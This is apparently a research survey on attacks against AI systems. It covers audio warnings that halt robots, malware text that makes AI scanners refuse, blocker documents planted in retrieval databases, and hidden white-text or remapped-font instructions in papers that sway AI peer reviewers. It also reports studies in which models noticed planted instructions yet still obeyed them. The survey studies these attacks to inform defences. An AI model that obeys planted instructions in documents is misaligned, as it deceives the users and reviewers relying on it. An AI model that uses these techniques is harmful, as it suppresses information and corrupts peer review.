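When instructed to ignore audio, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of spoken warnings about real hazards. GPT-5 Nano, which made the fewest hard stops under attack with that instruction, responded to 0.6%. A robot that ignores a hidden loudspeaker because of this instruction will probably also ignore a person shouting that someone's hand is caught.

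Let *x* be everything the model receives, including the transcript and the picture, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that it stops. If an attacker can produce exactly the same *x* as a real emergency, then *p*(*x*) is both the probability of stopping correctly in the emergency and the probability of stopping wrongly in the attack. A new prompt can raise or lower *p*(*x*), but it cannot make the model stop for the real warning and continue after the fake one.

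To do better, the system needs information that differs between the two cases, which the camera sometimes provides. Across all prompts, reports of spills or approaching children stopped the robot only about 2% of the time, presumably because the picture showed neither. A report of an overheating motor, which no camera could check, stopped it 10.9% of the time. A direct order to stop at once, which a picture offers little help in checking, stopped it 33.9% of the time.

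The attack caused hard stops in 2–4% of cases when the operator typed commands and the microphone carried only surrounding speech, compared with 5–14% when the operator's commands also arrived through the audio log. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying speakers before their words reach the model and using separate hardware for emergency stops, but they did not test either measure.

The robots' behaviour did not depend on a removable safety filter. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL from which another developer had removed most of the safety training. Its hard-stop rate was 14.5%, compared with 13.8% for the original. Heeding a warning appears to be part of following instructions in general. By contrast, a filter that blocks one of Zhang and colleagues' jumbled phrases has made a mistake, because the phrase doesn't correspond to any real danger. Better training could in principle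 correct that mistake without making the filter miss harmful requests, although neither of the two defences Zhang and colleagues tried achieved this.

### Strict filters or careless handling

Like the spyware, other malicious code in 2026 carried forbidden text to deter AI scanners. The security company ESET found weapons-related text in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine, and Socket, another security firm, reported similar text in malicious software packages. Neither company reported how often these attempts succeeded.

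Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, stresses that the attackers were exploiting the safety measures themselves. Zhang and colleagues also treat the safeguards as the source of the vulnerability. On this view, a stricter filter gives an attacker more harmless-looking text that can trigger it. A scanner without a filter would have read the file.

ESET puts more of the responsibility on the people who build the scanning process. It argues that no model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that missing output should lead to further checks. Socket's report, which Schneier quoted, describes the files as a danger to weak pipelines and notes that conventional detection methods still work on them.

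ESET's argument is convincing for scanners, because the attacker gains only if the software treats a refusal as a pass. If the software holds the file instead, the planted text works against the attacker, since a program that makes a scanner refuse to read it deserves a closer look. This remedy does not help the user of the maths assistant or the owner of the robot, because the refusal itself denies them the answer or finished task they wanted. Holding every refused item can also stop a service. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same dilemma when planted text kept newer reasoning filters busy. Limiting the filters' reasoning forces the operator to choose between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate ones.

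Stricter filters also make careful handling more work. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day and sends every refusal to a person. If the scanner refuses 0.1% of harmless files, that person has about ten to check each day. At 3% there are about 300, and the company will be tempted to accept refused files without checking them. A strict filter can therefore encourage the careless handling that ESET warns against.

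The evidence that strictness itself makes filters easier to trigger is weaker. Llama Guard became more vulnerable from version to version, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the later versions were also stricter with ordinary requests. The threshold example suggests that strictness and vulnerability should be linked, but a classifier's training can matter as much as its threshold.

Making safeguards visible involves another trade-off. Anthropic at first hid its restrictions on using Fable 5 for AI development. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and keep false positives very low. Visible refusals let users notice and report mistakes, but attackers can also use them to learn which text triggers the filter. The query-only attack on Llama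 Guard 3 needed only that information.

Some false positives are avoidable. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible military or criminal uses. In its announcement, it reported no test of whether an attacker could still trigger the classifier with planted text.

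## Planted documents that stop a search-based assistant from answering

To set off a safety filter, an attacker usually has to get text into the request itself. An attacker who can't do that may still be able to add a document to the database that the assistant searches. One such document can stop the assistant from answering a chosen question while it still answers all the others.

### From question to answer

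In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents fetched from a database when the question is asked. Suppose a kettle company has an assistant that answers staff questions using customer complaints, repair reports and manuals. The assistant works in five steps.

1. Before anyone asks anything, an embedding model converts each document into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
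2. An employee asks whether customers have reported cracked handles on a certain kettle. The embedding model converts this question into a vector too.
3. Software measures how close the question's vector is to each document's vector and fetches the *k* closest documents. Many experiments use *k* = 5.
4. The software joins the question and the fetched documents into one prompt, often with an instruction to use only these documents and to admit it if they don't contain the answer.
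5. The model writes its answer.

A manager who wants to hide the cracked handles could plant a blocker document, whose purpose is to make the model decline to answer a question. The blocker *b* has to meet two conditions. First, the search must fetch it for the target question *q*. If *D* is the database and *R* is the set of documents that the search fetches, then

*b* ∈ *R*(*q*, *D* ∪ {*b*}; *k*)

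Second, the model must decline to answer when it reads *q* together with the fetched documents. This condition is harder to meet because the manager controls only one of the five documents, and the other four may be genuine complaints about cracked handles.

### The jamming study

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that a single planted document, or blocker, can be enough to stop a search-based assistant from answering. They called the attack jamming. They first released the study in 2024, and most of the models they tested date from that year or earlier.

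Shafran and colleagues assume an attacker who can add one document to the database and edit it repeatedly, but can't change anyone else's. The attacker can also question the assistant and read its answers, but doesn't know which language model or embedding model it uses or how many documents it fetches. Their strongest assumption is that the attacker knows the exact wording of the victim's question, which they defend by pointing to standard questionnaires and applications with a fixed set of questions.

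Each blocker had one part that closely matched the question, so that the search would fetch it, and another meant to cause the refusal. The researchers compared three ways of producing the second part. The first was to write a plain instruction to refuse, which is indirect prompt injection. The second was to have GPT-4 Turbo write a passage that would make the question unanswerable. The third was automated trial and error, which gradually changed the text and kept the changes that brought the assistant's answer closer to a refusal. This produced gibberish with no instruction in it.

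The experiments used 100 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions, with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. The jamming rate is the share of questions that went unanswered once a blocker was added, counting only questions the assistant could answer without one. The table shows this rate for Natural Questions with Contriever, one of the two embedding models, when the attacker wanted the assistant to say it lacked information.

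| Source of the blocker | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 87% | 87% | 73% | 77% | 86% | 82% |
| Trial and error | 61% | 60% | 67% | 45% | 50% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 47% | 53% | 28% | 20% | 29% |

The plain instruction worked best here, but its success rate depended on the stated reason for refusing. With Mistral, the rate fell from 82% to 23% when the reason was that an answer would be false or misleading, while trial and error stayed at about 35%. Across all settings, trial and error blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of questions.

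The search fetched more than 97% of the trial-and-error blockers for their target questions and never fetched one for a different question in the test. The blocker taking a useful document's place does not fully explain the refusals, because the assistant lost at most 10% of its answers when the researchers fetched four documents instead of five and planted nothing.

Fetching more genuine documents weakened the attack without stopping it. With Vicuna 7B, the jamming rate fell from 72% at *k* = 3 to 39% at *k* = 5 and 26% at *k* = 10. With Llama-2 7B, the rate changed less, at 60%, 66% and 51%. Planting two or three blockers for the same question worked less well than planting one, probably because the researchers had developed each blocker separately and the blockers interfered with one another.

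Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. Transfer rates ranged from 0% to 19% among the six small models and never exceeded 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers developed directly against larger models jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o, but ten questions are too few to rank these models.

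### Defences against the first blockers

Shafran and colleagues found that the gibberish blockers made by trial and error were easy to detect. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. A perplexity filter would catch nearly all of them, but not the fluent blockers from GPT-4 Turbo or the plain instructions.

Rewording the question before the search also worked well, cutting the jamming rate to 2–16%. But the rewording alone made the assistant lose 5–14% of its answers, depending on the model, though it gained some answers to other questions. One question about the Hindu festival of Holi was reworded into Hindi, and Llama-2 7B then treated it as a question about Passover. If users choose from a fixed list of questions, an attacker could also predict the likely rewordings.

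The researchers also used 20 questions to test two kinds of extra training against prompt injection. StruQ, which teaches a model to answer correctly even when the data contains an attack, cut the success rate of plain-instruction attacks on Mistral from 70% to 20% but raised that of trial-and-error attacks from 35% to 50%. SecAlign, which also trains the model to avoid the attacker's preferred answer, held both attacks to 20% or less on all three models tested. However, SecAlign may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions.

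### Safety scores and admitting uncertainty

A model can score well on safety benchmarks and still be easy to jam. Shafran and colleagues compared their results with DecodingTrust, a set of tests covering toxicity, privacy and robustness, among other things. Llama-2 7B had the best overall score of the three models they compared and was the easiest to jam. It also ranked as the safest or among the safest on two other safety benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and ALERT.

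Shafran and colleagues conclude that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable. They compare only three models, which is too few to establish this, and DecodingTrust had tested a different version of one of them. There is good support for the narrower finding that none of these benchmarks checks whether a model still gives a harmless answer when one of its sources discourages it. The benchmarks reward a model for withholding harmful answers, and their robustness tests use small changes to the wording of a task.

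Training a model to admit uncertainty could make the problem worse. Suppose the genuine complaints alone would make a model 90% confident that handles are cracking, and the manager's document, which calls the reports disputed, lowers this to 60%. A model that answers whenever it is more than 50% confident would still report the cracks, but a more cautious one that requires 70% would decline to answer. That would be a good response if the reports really were in dispute, and nothing in the text shows that the manager invented the dispute.

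*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on this idea. The planted documents suggest that the sources conflict or that the matter is unsettled. The model then writes a fluent reply that discusses the subject but never commits to an answer. Between 80% and 98% of replies from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B were non-answers of this kind, and at most 14.5% were open refusals. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires facts from several documents) and FiQA (which covers finance).

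These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how readily they express uncertainty, and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues did not run one. Making models express uncertainty less readily would be a poor remedy, because they would guess more often when the documents lack an answer. A model could instead report that four complaints describe cracked handles and one document disputes them. That answer conveys the uncertainty and still gives the employee the information the manager wanted to hide.

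### Why selective silence is hard to notice

Suppose the kettle company's assistant receives 5,000 questions a day and normally fails to answer 10% of them, or 500. Ten employees a day ask about cracked handles. If the blocker works every time, the number of unanswered questions rises from 500 to 510. Chance alone would move the daily total by about 20 in either direction, so nobody watching the total would notice the attack. During an outage, all 5,000 questions would fail and complaints would begin within minutes.

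A 10% failure rate is not unusual. In the jamming study, the assistants failed to answer between 7% and 51% of questions without any attack, depending on the model, the embedding model and the collection. If the assistant tells an employee that the records contain too little information about cracked handles, the employee has no reason to suspect an attack, especially if the assistant then answers a question about warranty terms well. The employee may even conclude that there have been no complaints.

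A wrong answer makes a claim that somebody can check, but a refusal, as Shafran and colleagues point out, offers nothing to fact-check. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a planted document that names the correct answer, denies it and argues for a false one. If such a document led the kettle assistant to blame the cracks on misuse, an engineer could compare that claim with the repair reports.

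The attack does not hide the complaints completely, because an ordinary keyword search of the database would still find them, along with the blocker. A support worker who took one of the calls would also know that the assistant was wrong. The attack works best when the assistant is the only source, as it might be for a newly hired safety officer, or when nobody compares an automated report with the records.

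Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues ran the evasive replies they had produced through an existing refusal classifier, which flagged almost none of them. A company that only counted refusals would therefore miss these failures. To find them, it would have to check whether each reply answers the question, which is harder than spotting an apology.

### Blockers that provoke safety refusals

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) exploited the model's safety training by planting text that directed it to an openly forbidden request, so that it refused instead of answering the user. On HotpotQA, the attack stopped 94.7% of answers from GPT-3.5 and 79.3% from a 2023 version of GPT-4. On Natural Questions, it stopped only 25.4% of GPT-4's answers.

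The method no longer works well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated it on GPT-5.2 and got refusals for at most 5.6% of questions. The trial-and-error attack from the jamming study reached 20–25% on the same model. Newer models are better at ignoring commands and gibberish in fetched documents.

Li and colleagues then wrote blockers that contain neither. Each is a fluent, detailed document that makes the subject of the question appear restricted for legal, safety or discrimination reasons. The kettle manager's version might be a notice that a court has sealed all records about the handles. The model declines because answering seems improper, although the document contains no instruction to refuse. With one such document per question, GPT-5.2 declined 76.3% of questions from Natural Questions, 68.5% from MS-MARCO and 94.5% from HotpotQA. Across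 the nine models tested, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5, the lowest rate was 46%.

These blockers also transferred to other models. Documents developed only against Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, stopped 83.3% of answers from GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse over much the same risks, so a document that triggers a refusal in one model is likely to trigger one in another.

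This changes who could carry out the attack. Li and colleagues counted about 3,900 model calls for each trial-and-error blocker. An employee who edited a file and then questioned the company's assistant thousands of times would probably attract attention. The new blockers took about nine calls each, all to models the attacker chose. The attacker never queried the target and developed the blocker against an invented set of competing documents.

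That answers two questions that Shafran and colleagues had left open, namely whether an attacker needs many queries and whether the attacker needs an exact copy of the target's database. They had also asked whether an attacker could write natural-looking blockers that contain no instructions without help from a language model. Li and colleagues and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues show that natural-looking blockers work, but both teams used a language model to write them, so this third question remains open. It matters less in practice now that capable models are easy to obtain.

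### One text for many questions

Another open question was whether a universal blocker could prevent answers to a whole class of questions. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly answered this in *UniC-RAG*. They sorted 500 HotpotQA questions into 100 groups by similarity and made one text for each group. With Llama-3 8B, the 100 texts stopped about 85% of answers when the assistant fetched five documents and at least 93.6% when it fetched twenty. Fetching more documents helped the attack because each question could then also retrieve texts made for other groups.

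The attack needs access to the embedding model's weights, and it relies on explicit instructions to refuse, which newer models and filters handle better. Each text also covered only about five questions. Suo and colleagues' texts covered a similar number each on HotpotQA, where 785 texts reached 3,724 questions, but only about one each on Natural Questions, where 1,468 texts reached 1,452. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that one of their documents often affected three to five related questions. That could be enough for the kettle manager, since employees can ask about a cracked handle in only a limited number of ways.

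### Detecting the newer blockers

The defences that worked in the jamming study are much less effective against fluently written blocker documents. On Natural Questions, perplexity was little better than chance at detecting the documents that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues planted, and on FiQA the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones. Increasing the number of retrieved documents, *k*, from 4 to 10 raised the attack's success rate on Mistral 7B from 85.6% to 92.2%.

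Li and colleagues tested several defences on GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of questions that their blockers still stopped.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Filtering fetched documents for injected commands | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Checking each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
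| Checking new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screening new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defence helped much on all three collections. The command filter made matters slightly worse on two of them, probably because it removed genuine documents and left the blocker in place. The filter is still useful against cruder attacks. For example, Li and colleagues also tested an older attack that puts an order to refuse inside a false safety warning, and screening new documents with the filter cut that attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 87.7% to zero. The second check of refusals failed because the blocker gives a believable reason for refusing.

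Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues note that their attack is most plausible where outsiders can contribute documents, and that strict control over who adds what would reduce the risk. Public wikis and review sites can't be very strict, and a company that is strict would probably still let the kettle manager add documents.

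## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

Unlike someone who plants a blocker document, a scientific paper's author controls the whole file that a reviewer might give to a language model. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to do this, often because submissions are confidential, but some reviewers do it anyway. Authors have hidden text in their papers to get favourable reviews from those reviewers' models. Conference organisers have since hidden text in submissions to catch reviewers who use models.

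### The 2025 preprints

On 1 July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 manuscripts from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The manuscripts were on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such manuscripts, found by searching the site for similar wording six days later. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with four strengths to stress and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

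Lin found no such text on four other preprint sites or in published papers listed by Google Scholar. Searching for known phrases only finds papers that use them, so 18 is a minimum.

The idea seems to have started as a warning. A blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, traces it to a Twitter post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and others the following month, both intended to expose the weakness.

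One team of authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw its paper. Others defended the hidden instructions as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would reveal the use of AI without helping the author, for instance by requesting a review of a completely different paper. All 18 manuscripts contained instructions that favoured their authors. Lin adds that authors could get a good review if the trick succeeded and say it was a test if they were caught. The argument is convincing against these authors, but it doesn't rule out honest traps, which conferences later used.

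### New rules and a retraction

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct for its 2026 meeting. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also forbids them, and an offender can lose all their submissions. A third large conference, NeurIPS (2026), prohibits prompt injection and any other attempt to manipulate reviewing. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), most conferences reject a paper without review if they detect hidden instructions in it. In September, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that guidelines in South Korea also banned hidden prompts.

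By November 2026, hidden instructions had turned up in a paper published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. They told AI systems to praise the paper, avoid criticism and recommend acceptance. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, drew attention to the paper. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it for breaching its editorial policies. The authors had confirmed adding the text to a revised manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). They had put it in the data availability statement, in white one-point type.

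Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University who looks for misconduct in papers, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced but positive review, which an editor would be less likely to question than pure praise. It was missing from the published journal version.

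Finding hidden text in a paper does not show that a reviewer's model read it or that it changed the review. Researchers have measured the text's effect by simulating peer review.

### Text that people don't see

White text works because a PDF stores the words of a page separately from their colour. Software that reads the stored words picks up the white ones too. Software that turns the page into an image and then recognises the letters detects only what a person could see. Keuper (2025) tested both methods in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*. ChatGPT's website picked up white text and very small text from a PDF, but Gemini's website picked up neither. Mistral OCR, a text-extraction tool, found both in the PDF but neither in an image of the page.

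A remapped font hides the instruction behind other words. A PDF stores each letter as a numerical code, and the font contains a table that matches each code to a shape. Altering the table can make the code for one letter display another. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the file contains the word "model" but the page shows "human", because the font draws *m* as *h*, *o* as *u*, and so on. A reader sees a normal line of black type with no suspicious blank space. Copying the line into another program reveals the stored words, as does any tool that compares the extracted text with the visible page.

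### Praise that raised the score

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, January 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues tested three small models: Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They wrote four versions of one urology paper, one sound and three with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion. The hidden text, in white, described the article as excellent and recommended accepting it without revision. Each model reviewed each version 30 times under each condition.

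None of the models recommended acceptance without the hidden text, but they did in nearly 100% of reviews when it was included. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini's average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00, GPT-4o mini's from 3.14 to 4.85 and Claude's from 4.00 to 4.99.

The models also found fewer flaws. The share of reviews that identified every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Almost all of that change came from the version with flawed methods, where the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. For flaws in the results and discussion, the rate was below 0.5% even without the hidden text, so it could hardly fall further. The share of reviews that found at least one flaw fell significantly only for the results section, from 74.4% to 62.2%. An editor who ignored the inflated score and read only the criticisms would therefore still have had a worse review.

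Choi and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism. Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time the hidden text was present. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it asked for only minor revisions to every manuscript and gave significantly higher scores than it had without the hidden text. Lin, by contrast, had reported that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review. Lin's test was informal and used Gemini's chat service. Keuper found that the service didn't extract white text, so the model in Lin's test may never have received the instruction.

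Choi and colleagues' study used only variations of a single paper. Keuper's result is more general because it covers 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and ten models. Each model reviewed every paper three times, once unaltered, once with a planted sentence that called it really good and asked for high scores, and once with a planted sentence that called it really bad and asked for low scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro favourably rated 94% of the unaltered papers, 100% of those with planted praise and none of those with planted criticism. GPT-5-mini's figures were 54%, 100% and 0%. Human reviewers had given favourable ratings 43% of the time.

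Gemini 2.5 Pro already reviews papers generously, so hidden instructions asking for praise flipped only 6% of its verdicts, while those asking for criticism flipped 94%. An author therefore gains little by asking this model for praise.

### Acceptances turned into rejections

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, measured reversals in both directions. They collected 180 manuscripts on critical care and cardiology, half recent preprints and half papers from leading specialist journals, and removed anything that showed which were which. In July and August 2025 they uploaded each manuscript as a Word file to GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 and asked each model whether to accept or reject it.

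The researchers then inserted a line of white text between the abstract and the introduction. If the model had accepted the manuscript, they used the line to instruct it to disregard the good points, describe the weaknesses in detail and recommend rejection. If it had rejected the manuscript, they instructed it to do the opposite. In a third round, they left the line in place but changed their request to tell the model to rely only on its own evaluation, ignore any recommendation inside the manuscript, and report any that it found.

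The hidden line reversed 608 of 720 recommendations (84.4%) without the warning and 553 (76.8%) with it. The table divides these reversals by direction, and its last column shows how often each model reported the hidden text after the warning.

| Model | Accept to reject | Reject to accept | Accept to reject, warned | Reject to accept, warned | Reported the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 124 of 153 | 25 of 27 | 133 of 153 | 17 of 27 | 0% |
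| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 161 of 165 | 15 of 15 | 145 of 165 | 9 of 15 | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 177 of 177 | 3 of 3 | 177 of 177 | 2 of 3 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88 of 148 | 15 of 32 | 67 of 148 | 3 of 32 | 98.8% |
| All four | 550 of 643 | 58 of 77 | 522 of 643 | 31 of 77 | |

Most reversals were from accept to reject because the models had accepted almost everything at first. Many of those acceptances were reasonable. The four models accepted the 90 published papers in 346 of 360 cases, and those papers had already passed human review at good journals. Hidden instructions can therefore get valid work rejected, as well as helping bad work get accepted.

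The evidence for those rejections is also stronger than the evidence for the 58 new acceptances. Each model reviewed the clean version of a manuscript only once, so some verdicts might have changed on a second try even without hidden text. DeepSeek rejected only 3 of the 180 clean manuscripts, so chance cannot explain 177 new rejections. But if such a lenient model rejected a clean manuscript, it might well have accepted it the next time.

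Authors have no reason to ask for their own rejection. To plant a hidden instruction to reject a paper, a saboteur would need to alter the file before the reviewer received it, perhaps as a resentful co-author or by breaking into the submission system. Such instructions are therefore a much rarer danger in peer review than hidden requests for praise. They matter more in applications where rivals can write some of what the model reads.

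### Noticing the instruction and still following it

In Tomazini and colleagues' third round, DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts and still reversed 179 of its 180 recommendations. Gemini reported it in 45.5% and reversed 85.6% of its recommendations. The researchers describe this as a dissociation between awareness of the hidden text and resistance to it.

This is less strange in a model than it would be in a person, because of how a model produces a review. The warning required a recommendation and a report of any hidden text, and a model can write the report without letting it affect the recommendation. The hidden line stays in the input and keeps influencing every word the model generates. The rejection it called for is also easy to produce, because every paper has weaknesses. Once the model has written several paragraphs about them, a recommendation to reject follows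 naturally, even if a note about the suspicious line comes next. The probes that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell ran on gpt-oss-20b suggest another reason, that a model may keep only a loose record of who wrote which part of its input.

Some of the reversals may have been responses to apparent misconduct rather than obedience. A model that finds a concealed instruction in a manuscript might reject the paper for that reason, and the study would count this as a successful attack if the model had accepted the paper before. Claude's results fit this explanation. After the warning it reported nearly every hidden line, and it changed only 3 of 32 rejections to acceptances but 67 of 148 acceptances to rejections. Even before the warning, Claude had spotted the text in 19 manuscripts and declined to review them, citing ethical violations. Choi and colleagues' results are better evidence of obedience,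 because their models recommended accepting papers in which they had just pointed out flaws.

The warning reduced false acceptances from 58 of 77 to 31 of 77, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the numbers are small and there was no second clean review. The warning barely changed the number of rejections. Adding a similar warning to the prompt gives a reviewer some protection against dishonest authors when using Claude Opus 4, but little when using the other three models.

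### What separates resistant models from susceptible ones

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. At the start of each paper they put a one-line instruction to ignore earlier instructions and write only a positive review. They used a remapped font so that a reader would see something like a copyright notice instead. Ratings went up to 10, and the researchers treated 8 as the level of an accepted paper. The table covers only papers that a model rated below 8 without the instruction, and gives the share that it rated 8 or higher with it. The dates are those of the model versions.

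| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (December 2025) | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

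The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5.4 rated 88–97% of papers below 8, and many of them needed a large increase to reach 8. Gemini-3-Flash rated only 13–44% below 8, and the next rating down on ICLR's scale is 6, a single step away. But the gap remains when any increase is counted, since the instruction raised 73–74% of Gemini-3-Flash's low ratings and only 7–13% of GPT-5.4's.

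A recent release date does not guarantee resistance, since Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was the newest of the twelve. Size does not guarantee it either. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models, using ICLR 2025 submissions and conference templates with no scientific content. On a scale of 0 to 35, some of the texts raised Gemma 3 27B's average score by more than 12 points, while the similarly sized Qwen3 30B's score changed by little more than 2. In the worst case, the text flipped 86% of an open model's decisions. GPT-5's scores hardly changed, and those of the smaller GPT-5-mini rose by up to 1.8 points. Because of cost, the researchers tested the commercial models on only 50 of their 200 papers.

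Some models appear resistant because they follow instructions badly. In Keuper's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B barely reacted to the planted sentences, but they also gave ratings that did not exist on the ICLR form in 56–70% of their reviews. They ignored the operator's instructions about as readily as the attacker's, and a reviewer who needed ratings that fit the form would have chosen another model. GPT-5.4 shows that a model can follow the operator's instructions well without following instructions from others. Much of that difference probably comes from developers training models to give the operator's text priority over the contents of a document, but none of the researchers had access to the training.

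The wording of the attack also matters, as two experiments with GPT-5-mini suggest. In Keuper's, planted praise raised the model's share of favourable ratings from 54% to 100%. In Li and colleagues', at most 8.1% of the papers it had rated low reached the acceptance level. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, because Keuper counted a 6 as favourable. But Li and colleagues also used a well-known attack phrase that newer models may well have learned, whereas Keuper's sentence read like an opinion of the paper. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell saw the same pattern in agents, which ignored a familiar attack but followed an unfamiliar one.

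Li and colleagues varied the wording only for Gemini-3-Flash. The share of ICLR 2023 papers promoted to a score of 8 or more ranged from 32% with the weakest of five instructions to 100% with the strongest. Moving one instruction to another part of the paper changed the share from 48% to 87%, while repeating it up to nine times gave no advantage. GPT-5.4's rate of under 5% was measured with only one well-known sentence in one place, so a better attack might raise it.

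Li and colleagues also report that hidden instructions softened the criticism in reviews whose scores hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer weaknesses for 39% of its low-rated papers. This finding is weaker than it looks because the measure counts only the lists that became shorter. The rate was about a third even for GPT-5.4, and ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper could produce much of that.

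Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, train one model to write more effective hidden prompts and a second to give the same review with or without them. The second model resisted new attacks better than fixed defences did. Such training would not necessarily help against authors who hide nothing. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording the abstract without changing its scientific content raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 Mini had not raised any low-rated paper to 8. The rewording took about five minutes and a dollar per paper, and banning hidden text or scanning for it would not prevent it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* makes the same point about having an AI rewrite the whole paper, which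 raises scores and breaks no current conference rule.

### From one manipulated review to a decision

In all these simulations a model reads the whole file, writes the review and gives the verdict, and nobody checks it. A real paper usually has several reviewers, and an editor or a conference's area chair weighs their reports. Suppose three reviewers would each give a paper 5 out of 10, but one of them uses a model, which gives 8 because of the hidden text. The average rises to 6, which may or may not be enough for acceptance. The other two reports still describe the paper's faults, and a careful editor will ask why the third doesn't.

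An author also can't choose which reviewers use AI. If one reviewer in ten pastes the file into a susceptible model and copies the answer, a paper with three reviewers has a 27% chance of getting at least one such reviewer (1 − 0.9³) and a 0.1% chance of getting three. Adding a hidden instruction to praise the paper takes little effort and can improve a borderline paper's chances, but it rarely controls the outcome. A journal that lets a model screen submissions before any human sees them would lose most of the protection that comes from having several reviewers.

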